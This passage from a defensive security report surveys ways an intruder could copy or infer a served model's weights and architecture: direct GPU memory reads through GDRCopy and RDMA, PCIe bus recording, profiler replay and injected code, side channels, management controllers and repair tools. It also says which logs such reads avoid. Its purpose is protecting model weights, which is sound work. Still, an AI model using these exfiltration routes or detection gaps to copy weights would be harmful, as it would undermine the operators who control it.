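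NVIDIA's *Magnum IO GDRCopy* lists UCX, OpenMPI and NVSHMEM among the communication libraries that use GDRCopy. It may therefore be installed on a serving host as a dependency, without anyone having considered what it exposes. Loading its kernel driver requires root. After that, programs can use it without root, but a process can still pin only its own memory.

Reading through GDRCopy is much slower than writing, because the CPU cannot fetch data from the window in large bursts. NVIDIA's example on a V100, a GPU from 2017, shows about 530 MB per second for reads and 9,600 MB per second for writes. At the read rate, a program could still copy 125 GB of weights in about four minutes.

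GPUDirect Storage extends the direct path to drives, letting the storage adapter move data between a drive and device memory without a copy in host memory. This can help a large model load faster. A program can also use it to write device memory straight to a drive. A search of host memory would then find no copy of the weights, although the storage system would still record a large write.

Operators who encrypt stored weights may gain little from GPUDirect Storage, because if the CPU decrypts the files, the data has to pass through host memory anyway. The direct path helps only if the drive handles the encryption or a program decrypts the data on the GPU. Otherwise, operators lose almost nothing by switching GPUDirect Storage off on serving hosts, and doing so removes one way of copying the weights out.

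### What the logs show

Linux can record the ptrace call that attaches a debugger if the operator has set up an audit rule, and the debugger also appears in the list of running programs. Direct reads over PCIe are much harder to notice. The host can record how someone obtained access, but usually not what they read.

GPUDirect RDMA is slow to set up because pinning memory can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises developers to keep memory pinned after a transfer in case the program needs it again. Later transfers are fast and can bypass the operating system's kernel. A kernel log might therefore contain one event from when the service started and no record of the terabytes transferred afterward.

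| Way of reading | Traces of the setup | Traces of each later read | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger | A ptrace call, if an audit rule covers it | None by default, but the debugger remains visible as a program | Stops at a breakpoint |
| Root through a BAR window | The opening of the window, if an audit rule covers it | None | Little or none |
| GPUDirect RDMA | The loaded module, and BAR1 use | Byte counts on the network card and switch | Some competition for PCIe bandwidth |
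| GDRCopy | The loaded driver, and BAR1 use | None | Little or none |

Operators can monitor BAR1 use with nvidia-smi or with NVML, the programming interface behind it. An unexplained rise on a host that normally pins little memory would be worth investigating. But these tools show only how much BAR1 space is in use, not which device reads it or how often. The driver may also reuse an existing mapping when a program pins the same memory twice, so a second reader may not raise the figure. Someone who reads memory through the sliding window in BAR0 does not need BAR1.

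Network monitoring must also cover the direct path, because RDMA traffic bypasses the host's ordinary network software and a firewall or packet recorder on the host will miss it. Anyone who relies on a cap on outbound traffic to protect the weights should therefore enforce it in the switches, where root on the serving host also cannot change it. For the same reason, audit records are much more useful if the host immediately sends them to a machine that its administrators do not control.

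### Recording the traffic between CPU and GPU

Someone with physical access can bypass the host's software by recording the traffic on the PCIe bus. Hardware engineers do this to investigate unreliable connections, using a protocol analyser that sits between a card and its slot and captures the traffic.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Hermes Attack* (2020, presented at USENIX Security 2021) that such a recording can be enough to rebuild a neural network completely. They considered a company that sells its model inside a device, such as a surveillance system, to a customer who would like to stop paying the licence fee. They assumed that the vendor had protected the host and the GPU well, but the traffic between the two was unencrypted.

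To prepare for the attack, the researchers ran models they already knew and learned how the traffic reflected each type of layer. The GPU executes characteristic code for each type, so they could build a database that linked code to layers. They then recorded the traffic while the unknown model classified a single image. The recording contained between one and four million packets of returned data, which arrived out of order. Only 1% to 2% of the captured packets were useful.

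Zhu and colleagues tested three image classifiers on three consumer GPUs, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. They recovered the architecture, the settings of each layer and all the weights. On 10,000 test images, each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy of original and copy | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit classifier | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
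| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

The copies differed in structure from the originals only in harmless ways. For example, they lacked dropout layers, which have no effect after training. Zhu and colleagues compared their results with eight earlier attacks that used other signals, such as power consumption or timing. None of those attacks had recovered the architecture, layer settings and weights together.

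The experiment is weaker evidence about a large language model on a modern server. The trillion-parameter example has about 67,000 times as many parameters as the biggest of the three models. Zhu and colleagues' analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and they reported that recording a 500 MB version of VGG16 would slightly exceed this. They pointed to an analyser with a 64 GB buffer, but that is only about half of one GPU's 125 GB share, and a model spread over eight GPUs has eight connections to record. They also suggested capturing a model a few layers at a time over several runs.

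Timing is another obstacle, but fitting an analyser gets around it. The weights cross the bus only when the serving program loads them, so the recording has to cover the program's start. Fitting the analyser means taking the host out of service, and the program loads the weights again when the host returns. Observing the bus is therefore a realistic concern during repairs, when an outsider has both the instrument and a reason to attach it. A repair team can avoid exposing the real weights by testing the connection with made-up ones, which work just as well.

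Zhu and colleagues considered several defences and found encrypting the PCIe traffic the most direct, but consumer GPUs of the time could not do it. Disguising the data would make the attack harder but not prevent it. Adding misleading traffic from another process would not help much, because an attacker could tell the processes apart by their channels. Moving part of the work to the CPU would hide some of the model but make it run much more slowly.

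NVIDIA's confidential computing now provides the encryption, and Gu and colleagues judge that it makes this kind of reconstruction more difficult. They still found that an observer on the host could learn some information. Some messages that coordinate work between the CPU and an H100 had unencrypted headers, which let them follow the sequence of commands and sometimes infer a command's type. In another experiment, they timed 4,394 small memory transfers and could distinguish those of 4,096 bytes from those of 256 bytes or fewer. They did not recover any weights in either experiment.

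## What profilers and performance counters reveal about a model

A profiler measures a running program so that engineers can see where it spends its time. It mostly records names, sizes, durations and totals, which can reveal a model's architecture but not its weights. However, some profilers copy device memory while they work or run code that can read all of it. An operator therefore has to consider both the file a profiler produces and the access it needs to do so.

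### Timelines, counters and injected code

A GPU program runs as a long sequence of functions called kernels. One kernel may multiply two matrices, and the next may rescale the result. Profilers differ in how they observe these kernels.

Some profilers record a timeline of when each kernel starts and ends. NVIDIA's timeline profiler, Nsight Systems, collects data through CUPTI, a library for building profiling tools. The reports listed in NVIDIA's *Nsight Systems User Guide* cover CUDA calls, kernels, and memory operations by size and duration. An engineer might use a timeline to find that the GPU keeps waiting for the CPU between kernels. An ordinary timeline doesn't use performance counters, so someone who controls how the serving program starts can usually record one without root.

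Other profilers read performance counters, the hardware registers that count events such as bytes read from memory. NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute*, an interactive profiler for kernels, shows how heavily a kernel used the arithmetic units and memory, and why groups of threads had to wait. DCGM, NVIDIA's software for monitoring many GPUs, can read some counters continuously. It reports averages for the whole GPU, such as the share of time the memory was busy, without linking them to a kernel.

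A third method adds code to the program. NVBit, a research tool from NVIDIA, inserts instructions into compiled kernels as the program runs, so an engineer can record every address a kernel reads. Compute Sanitizer inserts its checks in a similar way.

| Method | Tools | What it records | Access to memory contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Nsight Systems, CUPTI | Names, launch sizes and times of kernels; sizes and times of memory copies | None needed |
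| Counters for each kernel | Nsight Compute | Bytes moved, instructions executed, reasons for waiting | Copies device memory when it repeats a kernel |
| Counters for the whole GPU | DCGM | Average activity of memory, arithmetic units and links | None needed |
| Injected code | NVBit, Compute Sanitizer | Whatever the inserted code collects | Everything the program can read |

### Why some profilers copy or read the weights

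A GPU can't collect every measurement in a single run, so Nsight Compute runs the same kernel several times and reads different counters each time, a method called kernel replay. Many kernels overwrite their own input, so a second run would start from different data. To prevent this, the profiler saves device memory before the first run. Before each later run, it restores whatever the kernel changed.

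CUPTI offers the same function to other profiling tools. eunomia-dev's *CUPTI Checkpoint API Tutorial* explains how a tool can use it to save and restore the GPU's state. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Unknown error when attempting to profile kernel with Cuda/OpenGL interop* attributes a profiling failure to the step that saves memory for replay.

The profiler does not know in advance which memory a kernel will change, so the copy it saves can include weights that the kernel only reads. A serving program leaves little device memory free, so the copy has to go into host memory, where someone with the right to debug the program could read it. The weights are exposed much as they are in a checkpoint, but for less time, because the profiler discards the copy afterwards and leaves it out of the report.

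Engineers can avoid the copy by requesting only as many counters as the GPU can collect in one run. They can also use application replay, which NVIDIA introduced in *Nsight Compute 2020.2*, to rerun the whole program instead of individual kernels. A serving program then has to reload the model for every run, so this is practical on a test machine but not on a live host. Range replay, described in NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Profiling with the Latest Nsight Compute*, repeats a series of kernels together. It helps when kernels have to run at the same time, but the profiler still has to restore memory between repetitions.

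Injected code can read device memory directly, without a saved copy, because it runs inside the kernel with the program's own access. NVBit's usual output may be a harmless list of addresses, but a small change to the inserted code would make it record the values stored there. Anyone allowed to load such a tool can therefore read the weights, and whoever controls the program's start-up configuration can generally load one without root. Restricting performance counters doesn't prevent this, since the inserted code can work without them.

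### How a profile shows the architecture

Large language models are stacks of nearly identical layers, and each layer runs roughly the same kernels in the same order. If the sequence repeats 80 times for every token, the model probably has 80 layers. Kernel names add more detail, because NVIDIA's matrix libraries often include the numerical format in them and a company may name its own kernels after the techniques they implement.

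Kernel launch sizes reveal layer widths. When a program launches a kernel, it specifies how many blocks of threads to run. In a simple matrix multiplication, each block computes one tile of the result. If a tile is 128 columns wide and 64 blocks cover the width of the result, the matrix has between 8,065 and 8,192 columns. Designers prefer round numbers, so 8,192 is the best guess. If the program has split the matrix by columns across eight GPUs, the full width is eight times as large.

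A timeline that covers model loading can be even more precise, because it gives the size of each copy into device memory. Suppose the program copies each matrix separately and stores one byte per weight, and one copy is 234,881,024 bytes. Dividing by the known width of 8,192 gives exactly 28,672 for the other dimension.

Modern serving programs are harder to interpret than this. They combine several operations in one kernel, and some kernels launch the same number of blocks whatever the size of the matrix. Serving engines also record a sequence of kernels as a CUDA graph and launch it in one step, which can hide the individual kernels in a coarse timeline. Nsight Compute can recover some of that detail. According to NVIDIA, recent versions let users read a graph's structure, dependencies and node parameters from the report file through Python.

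Profiles are small and engineers share them readily, for example when they ask a colleague or NVIDIA for help with a slow kernel. An operator who considers the architecture secret should therefore treat profiles as confidential.

### Estimating the number of parameters

Even without kernel names, memory traffic can indicate roughly how large a model is. In each decoding step, the model produces the next token for every conversation in the current batch. The GPU has to read all the weights it uses in that step from device memory, because its caches are far too small to hold them. An H100, for example, has 50 MB of level-2 cache.

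Suppose the memory of each GPU can deliver 8 TB per second, a counter shows it busy 40% of the time, and the model completes 128 decoding steps per second. Each GPU then reads 3.2 TB per second, or 25 GB per step. Eight GPUs read 200 GB per step, which suggests about 200 billion active parameters at one byte each. The general calculation is:

active parameters ≈ number of GPUs × (bytes read per GPU per step − other traffic) ÷ bytes per parameter

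If each GPU is known to hold 125 GB of weights, as in the trillion-parameter example, the traffic also shows that the model uses only a fifth of them in a step, so it is probably a mixture of experts. The parameter estimate depends heavily on the numerical format, because the same traffic would mean 400 billion parameters at four bits each, or 100 billion at two bytes each.

The attention cache is a large source of error. In each step, the GPU reads this stored record of every conversation as well as the weights. *The 1/W Law* (2026), a study of energy use in inference, puts the cache at about 55 KB per token on each of eight GPUs for Llama-3.1-70B. Calculating from the model's dimensions at 16 bits gives about 41 KB. With 64 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, the cache would add between 21 and 28 GB per GPU per step, about as much as the weights in the example. Someone who mistook it all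 for weights would estimate between 370 and 425 billion parameters instead of 200 billion. The error is much smaller on a host with few, short conversations. An observer can also separate cache traffic from weight traffic by comparing short conversations with long ones, since only the cache traffic grows with their length.

Batching causes a different mistake. The GPU reads a weight once for the whole batch, so the observer has to divide the traffic by the number of steps, not tokens. With 64 conversations in the batch, dividing by tokens would reduce the estimate from 200 billion to about 3 billion. The observer can usually work out the number of steps from how fast one reply appears, unless the serving program produces several tokens per step.

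In a mixture-of-experts model, a larger batch also increases the number of weights that the GPU reads, because different tokens use different experts. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight of them, chosen at random. One token uses about 3% of the experts, while 32 tokens use 64% and 128 tokens use 98%. On a busy host, the estimate therefore approaches the total number of parameters instead of the number active for each token. Real routing is less even. If the operator places whole experts on different GPUs, one GPU's traffic may also not represent the other seven.

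Counters that measure how busy the processors are give even less reliable estimates. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) measured the same type of matrix multiplication in the same model, with the same context length and batch size. The standard utilization counter read about 97% when the GPU processed a prompt from the beginning, but about 9% when most of the prompt was already cached. Someone relying on counters alone, without knowing the workload, could easily misjudge the model's size by a factor of two or more.

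### The attack that made NVIDIA restrict the counters

A side channel is an indirect measurement, such as time or power, that reveals something a program was not meant to disclose. In October 2018, researchers at the University of California, Riverside published *Rendered Insecure*, which showed that GPU performance counters could act as one. Tom's Hardware's *Et Tu, GPU?* summarizes three attacks that could expose a user's passwords, track their activity online, and reveal the structure of a secret neural network. These attacks were possible because the counters also reflected the work of other programs on the same GPU, and any user could read them at the time.

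NVIDIA responded with a security notice in November 2018 and new drivers in February 2019. NVIDIA (2018) rated the severity at 2.2 out of 10 (low), while INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists it at 5.5 (medium). The attacker needs an account on the machine, according to NVD's *CVE-2018-6260*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. An attacker can't exploit the flaw over the network.

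NVIDIA has by default restricted GPU performance counters to administrators since driver versions 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. According to *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, NVIDIA's help page for the resulting error, a Linux user needs root or the broad capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Since the R565 drivers, the narrower CAP_PERFMON is also enough. The R610 drivers let an administrator grant individual accounts separate permissions for profiling and tracing, and an older driver setting can still reopen the counters to everyone.

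The restriction was designed for GPUs shared by strangers. A host that serves a single company's model normally isn't shared this way, so there the restriction determines which of the company's own engineers and programs may read the counters. It has no effect on root, but CC-On mode disables the counters for everyone.

Two attacks published in 2020 used related signals to infer a network's layers. *Leaky DNN* inferred their types and order from the delays that occur when a GPU switches between two users' programs, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). *DeepSniffer* used patterns in the network's memory traffic. Both attacks predate today's large language models, and *Leaky DNN* applies only where an outsider can run programs on the same GPU.

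### Newer attacks on power, NVLink and expert routing

Power and temperature readings remained open to ordinary users after NVIDIA restricted the performance counters. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues used these readings to identify transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They imagined an attacker renting one partition of a GPU while the victim's model runs in another. The partitions have separate memory and processors, but the sensors measure the whole GPU.

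The researchers recorded power and temperature about seven times a second with nvidia-smi, which can do this without special privileges. They found that power use rose in steps as a small translation model produced more words. They then recorded 100 two-minute traces of each model on an A40, a data-centre GPU from 2020, and trained a classifier on 80% of the traces. It identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and a vision model's with about 91%. They report 100% accuracy for the number of layers and attention heads (the parallel parts of a layer that relate words to one another).

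These figures overstate what an attacker could learn about an unknown model. The classifier chose between configurations from its training data, and the language models listed in the study had at most about three billion parameters. The researchers also let the GPU cool to the same temperature before each recording. They report accuracy above 89% with other processes running, but the activity of a busy language model varies much more than that test could capture.

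Later measurements show that a GPU's power draw depends strongly on its workload and on how many GPUs run the model. *The 1/W Law* cites an H100 that drew 300 watts with one conversation and 600 watts with 128. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B used 551 watts on a single H100 but only 439 watts per GPU on four. An attacker would have to know the load and the number of GPUs to separate their effects from that of the model's size.

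Power use is still related to the model being run. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) predicted average power from public information about 42 models and eight types of GPU. For GPUs left out of the training data, the median error was at most 3.4% when the GPU processed work in bulk and 13.5% when it answered requests as a server. Identifying a model from its power use is harder, because many combinations of model and workload use the same amount of power.

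In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) ran a spy program on one GPU while a victim program used others connected by the same NVLink links. The spy repeatedly sent 256 bytes over a link and measured the delay, which grew when the victim was also sending data. This needed no special privilege. Where the driver allowed it, the spy also read NVLink counters. Some counted only the spy's own traffic, but others counted the combined traffic of all programs on the link.

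The researchers tested 18 programs, including ten neural networks in training, on a machine with P100 GPUs and a Google cloud machine with V100s. The table gives each test's best F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications into one measure where 100% is perfect.

| Machine and GPUs used | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| P100, two GPUs | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| P100, eight GPUs | 82.3% | 90.9% |
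| V100, two GPUs | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| V100, eight GPUs | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Counters helped, but timing alone was often enough to recognize a program, so restricting the counters weakens this attack without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues also got around the restriction in the cloud, where customers can install an older driver in their own virtual machine. Using an older driver, they read counters for a link to a GPU in another virtual machine and identified which 3D character that GPU was rendering, with F1 scores above 88%. Timing did not work across virtual machines.

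The evidence is weaker for current serving hosts because the P100 and V100 date from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers left NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs in newer servers, for future work. They recognized known networks but did not recover their layer sizes.

*MoEcho* (2025) attacks the users' data instead. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which experts process each token, so the pattern of expert use can reveal something about a prompt. *MoEcho* measured how much work each expert received on an A6000, a workstation GPU, by reading performance counters through NVIDIA's profiling tools. To find the order in which the experts ran, the attacker needed only timing. The attacker cleared a shared cache of address translations and later timed memory accesses to see which translations the victim had used. Restricting the counters would block the workload measurement but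 not the timing attack.

### How far these measurements reach towards the weights

None of these counter or timing attacks recovered a model's weights. A count of bytes read is the same whether a weight is 0.3 or 0.7. Measurements that do vary with the data, such as how often each expert is used, combine the effects of many weights and of the users' text.

A program that can already read the weights could use a side channel to send them covertly to another program. Zhang and colleagues built such a channel over NVLink, in which the sender signals a one or a zero by either delaying the receiver's transfers or leaving them alone. Its best rate was 70.59 kilobits per second, with 4.78% of the bits wrong. At that rate, sending 100 GB would take about 131 days and sending a terabyte about three and a half years. The data would reach only another GPU on the same machine. Covert channels matter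 more for keys, prompts and details of the architecture than for weights.

Physical measurement can recover individual weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used an electromagnetic probe held near the GPUs of two small NVIDIA Jetson boards running EfficientNet, an image classifier. Manufacturers build these boards into devices such as cameras and drones.

The method relies on how a GPU multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. After each multiplication, the GPU replaces the running total in a register with a new one, and the electromagnetic signal depends slightly on how many bits change. An attacker who knows the input and the previous total can predict how many bits would change for each plausible value of the next weight. The correct value gives the predictions that best match the signal over many recordings. For 16-bit weights, the researchers tested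 about 35,000 candidates.

The researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers on the older board and 316 from one layer on the newer one. The first attack needed up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect. Extracting each weight then took six minutes for 16-bit weights and five minutes for 8-bit weights. At that rate, recovering a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 9.5 million years on one machine, or 9.5 years on a million machines in parallel. The researchers lacked the computing power to extract even the whole of EfficientNet, which has a few million parameters, but they thought a well-funded company or state could do it.

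The attacker also needs to know the architecture, open the device, remove the heatsink and practise on identical hardware. A data-centre GPU has many more processors than a Jetson board, and the researchers expected that attacking a very large model might require several probes. NVIDIA acknowledged their findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

The same group later made the attack more efficient. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network that used Tensor Cores, the matrix units that also run large language models. The attack typically needed between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings, down from millions in the earlier attack, because it modelled the signal of a whole group of threads instead of one. Combining several measurements of the same weight reduced this to about 10,000 in one case.

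The researchers also placed an antenna up to a metre from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, running a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The antenna picked up signals related to the weights, even through glass. To test extraction, they assumed they already knew seven weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They say the long-range attack is not yet practical. It could become relevant sooner for a company that has adapted a public model by training a small set of extra weights, because only those would be secret. Metal shielding would block the signal at a distance, but it would not stop an attacker who can open the server and place a probe on the chip.

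## Health monitoring, management controllers and repair tools

Monitoring programs run all the time on every serving host, unlike debuggers and profilers, which engineers start when they have a problem to solve. Monitoring reports don't include the contents of device memory. Data centres also rely on management controllers and the manufacturer's repair tools, which can give someone control of the whole host and, through it, access to the weights.

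### What nvidia-smi and NVML report

nvidia-smi gets most of its data from NVML, and other monitoring programs call the same library. NVIDIA lists what it reports:

- temperature, power draw and clock speeds, with the reason for any slowdown
- memory errors, and how many faulty rows of memory the GPU has replaced with spare ones
- the share of time that the GPU was running a kernel or accessing its memory
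- how much device memory and BAR1 space is in use
- the name, process number and memory use of each program on the GPU
- serial numbers, firmware versions and, on some systems, the GPU's slot in the chassis

Ordinary users can normally read all of this. Changing the power limit or the error-correction mode requires root, and so does resetting the GPU.

Memory use can reveal a model's size during start-up. It climbs as the weights load, then jumps when the serving engine reserves memory for its own use. If it pauses at 125 GB on each of eight GPUs and then jumps to 170 GB, the weights probably take up about 1 TB in total. Memory use reveals little on a host that is already running, because serving engines usually reserve nearly all the memory that the weights leave free.

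The readings can also help a defender. nvidia-smi reports how much data the GPU sent over PCIe in the last 20 milliseconds. A bulk copy through a BAR window leaves no log entry, but it should raise this figure while it runs. The figure doesn't identify the recipient, and on a host that uses GPUDirect RDMA, ordinary traffic could hide the copy.

### DCGM health checks and driver error logs

DCGM reads GPU counters and also checks GPUs for faults. NVIDIA's *Health Monitoring* describes passive checks that compare recent readings with fixed rules while the GPU keeps working. For example, DCGM flags a GPU that resends data over PCIe more than eight times in a minute. A "healthy" result means only that no active rule found a problem.

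DCGM also has active diagnostics, which run their own workloads on the GPU. The operator has to take the GPU out of normal service before running them. NVIDIA's *Diagnostics* divides them into deployment, hardware, integration and stress tests. These tests report results and measurements, not data from the model.

The driver writes GPU errors to the operating system's log under numbers called XIDs. XID 94 means that the GPU stopped a memory error from spreading, and XID 95 means that it failed to. Each entry identifies the GPU and often the program. It may give a memory address, but it doesn't include the data stored there. Engineers use the number to decide whether to restart the program or to reset or replace the GPU.

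Operators often run DCGM as root, and it needs root or one of the capabilities described earlier to read performance counters. An intruder who takes over a monitoring program that runs as root can read the weights, even if the program normally reports only temperatures and errors. Operators should therefore control updates to such a program as strictly as updates to the serving program.

### Monitoring data on the public internet

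Many operators use DCGM Exporter, which publishes DCGM's readings over the network for a central monitoring system to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Lava, which found more than 2,000 servers publishing these readings on the internet without requiring a login. The readings covered over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and the servers belonged to nearly 300 organizations.

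Anyone could see which GPUs a server had, how busy they were and whether they were failing. This would help an attacker choose a target but would not reveal any weights. Identifying the model would also be difficult, because monitoring systems usually collect power and temperature readings much less often than Chaudhuri and colleagues did.

About a quarter of the servers also exposed pages for profiling the exporter itself. An attacker could crash the exporter by sending these pages enough simultaneous requests to exhaust its memory, and this might also slow the model. A crash would also stop the readings that might reveal a bulk copy of the weights. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and now disables the pages by default. Help Net Security advises upgrading the exporter to version 4.8.2 or later.

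### What a management controller can do

The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and network interface, so it keeps working when the host's operating system has failed or the main server is off. The host's security software doesn't monitor it.

The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025) lists what someone can do after logging in to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). They can use the server as if a monitor and keyboard were attached, switch its power on and off, update server and GPU firmware, and read GPU temperatures and performance counters. The white paper calls this access "extremely powerful" and warns that the effects could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. In confidential computing mode, the GPU limits the BMC to basic health data.

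A BMC usually connects to a GPU over a slow management bus. At the bus's basic speed of 100 kilobits per second, copying one GPU's 125 GB share of the trillion-parameter model would take about 116 days. The BMC's control over the host is the greater danger, because an intruder could use it to change the host's firmware or operating system, then wait for the serving program to load the weights.

Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* explains that on many servers, root on the host can also control the BMC through an internal channel that needs no separate password. A malicious customer with root on a rented bare-metal server could therefore tamper with the BMC and affect whoever rents the server next, unless the provider closes the channel or reinstalls the BMC's firmware between customers.

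Some of NVIDIA's newest systems have a second controller, the HGX Management Controller, for the GPU board. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw in the GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to this controller. A review of BMC access therefore has to cover the GPU board's controller too.

### The OpenBMC login flaw

In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 vulnerabilities in BMCs and similar devices from eight vendors. One of the most serious affects OpenBMC, open-source firmware that Supermicro uses in its newest servers and NVIDIA uses in its BlueField network processors. According to Kerner, an attacker can send an invalid value during login, which makes the BMC accept a default key from OpenBMC's code instead of the user's password. The attacker can then log in as any user.

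todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, runZero's disclosure of 15 September, rates the OpenBMC flaws as critical. Moore's findings also changed the estimate of how many BMCs are easy to enter. Before them, an attacker could get into about 12% of the BMCs on companies' internal networks without cracking a password. With the new flaws, the share was about a third. On the public internet it rose from 8% to 21%. The internal figure comes from runZero's customers, so it may not represent AI data centres. Moore did find servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a login page that needed no password.

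Even a BMC without this flaw may have a weak password. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the internet, of which 24,650 sent a password hash to anyone who asked. An attacker can test guesses against the hash on another machine, so the BMC records no failed logins. Supermicro's factory passwords consist of ten capital letters, and eight GPUs could try every combination in about an hour. Lava recovered two such passwords at an American company that rents out GPU servers. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

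Attackers already use BMC flaws. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the first BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* describes two flaws that let attackers install malicious BMC firmware despite the checks meant to prevent it. Reinstalling the host's operating system would not remove such firmware, so an intruder may be hard to remove.

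Software that manages a whole fleet is another target, because one flaw in it can affect many servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) lists 14 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's software for managing bare-metal servers. One was a hard-coded login credential, which NVIDIA rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA fixed all 14 in version 2.0.

### Debug ports, signed firmware and field diagnostics

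JTAG is a standard electrical interface for testing chips and circuit boards. An engineer connects an instrument to contacts on the board and, depending on the chip, can stop its processors and read their registers or memory. Chip makers usually lock the most powerful functions before they sell a chip, and unlock them only for someone with the right key. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU disables JTAG in confidential computing mode, but they don't explain who can use it when that mode is off. An operator should ask NVIDIA this before letting anyone attach an instrument to a GPU that holds weights.

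Some boards connect the main processor's JTAG debug port to the BMC so that engineers can use it remotely. On such a board, a stolen BMC password may give access to the debug port too.

Debug firmware is a version of a chip's internal software that may record more information or reopen functions that the production version closes. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so operators and intruders can't run their own, and NVIDIA decides who gets a debug version. The signature proves that the firmware came from NVIDIA but doesn't prove that it is the production version, so a reviewer has to check the version as well.

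Field diagnostics are the manufacturer's tests for deciding whether hardware is faulty. NVIDIA requires a separate offline tool for complete hardware validation and for returns. DCGM's results aren't enough, because other software on the host can affect them. These offline tests generally need root and direct control of the GPU. Any technician who can run them could also read leftover weights, so the operator should erase device memory first.

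### What leaves with a repair

A repair often starts with a support request. NVIDIA's bug-report script collects driver settings, error logs and nvidia-smi output into an archive. The archive normally contains no data from GPU memory, but it can include host names, program names and hardware details. A server maker's support archive may also include general system logs, which might contain users' prompts if a serving program logged them. Engineers can open these archives and remove sensitive material before sending them.

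The nvidia-smi tool can produce a debug log that it encrypts for NVIDIA, so the operator can't check what the log contains. An operator with strict rules may have to prohibit these logs on hosts that have held weights, or get a written description of the logs' contents from NVIDIA.

Crash files are more dangerous. Besides the GPU core dumps described earlier, Linux can save host memory to a file when the operating system itself crashes. Administrators usually configure this file to exclude memory that belongs to ordinary programs. Without that setting, it may contain prompts and copies of the weights left in host memory after the model was loaded.

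A returned GPU board also carries some data in its InfoROM, a small permanent store for its configuration, lifetime error counts and a "black box" record of its operation. No one could reconstruct a model from this data. A complete server is a greater risk because its drives may hold core dumps, checkpoints or memory that the operating system moved to disk. The operator can remove the drives before returning the server, and should also clear the BMC's settings and passwords.

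### Device memory after a power cut

HBM is a type of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge and has to refresh it many times a second. Without power, the charges leak away. At normal temperatures, most of the data disappears within seconds or a few minutes, so a GPU that has been without power for a day no longer contains weights. Cooling the chips makes the data last longer.

An attacker would have to recover the data quickly. They could move an ordinary memory module to another computer and read it there, but HBM is part of the GPU package, so they would have to restore power to the same GPU and read its memory before any software overwrote it. NVIDIA notes that the driver scrubs memory when it starts with error correction on, which should overwrite what is left. However, NVIDIA mentions this to explain high utilization readings and doesn't promise that scrubbing erases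 everything.

The GPU may stay powered while the operating system restarts, so the weights can survive in its memory until something overwrites them. Before a repair, an operator should therefore switch the server off completely for several minutes. This causes little disruption on a host that has already stopped serving.

nvidia-smi also lists a setting called DRAM encryption, though NVIDIA's description doesn't name the GPUs that support it. Like any encryption of device memory, it could stop someone with a physical probe but not someone with a debugger.

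### Ranking the tools by what they can take

The table ranks the tools from least to most dangerous on an ordinary host without confidential computing.

| What the tool can take | Tools | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Health data: hardware details, load, errors and program names | nvidia-smi, NVML, DCGM health checks, driver logs | Usually an ordinary account; sometimes root for the logs |
| Counters: the model's approximate size and activity | DCGM's activity measurements, Nsight Compute without replay | Root, CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_PERFMON |
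| Traces: much of the architecture | Nsight Systems and other CUPTI timelines | Control of how the serving program starts |
| Memory, through the serving program: weights and conversations | Debuggers, full core dumps, checkpoints, kernel replay, injected code, GPUDirect RDMA, GDRCopy | The right to debug the program, control of its start-up, or code inside it |
| Memory, through control of the host or GPU | BAR windows, the BMC, field diagnostics, JTAG, debug firmware | Root, a BMC login, or physical access; for some, NVIDIA's authorization |

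A reviewer can place a new tool in the table by asking four questions:

1. What could the tool read with the access it has, if someone altered it?
2. What does it save by default, and which settings would make it save more?
3. Where does its output go, and who can open it there?
4. Can someone use it without an account on the host, for example through the BMC or a network port?

The answer to the first question should decide the tool's rank, because the other answers can change with a configuration file or an update. For example, a vendor's monitoring program that runs as root and loads a library into the serving program belongs at least with the debuggers, even if it displays only temperatures and response times.

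## Restricting the tools without confidential computing

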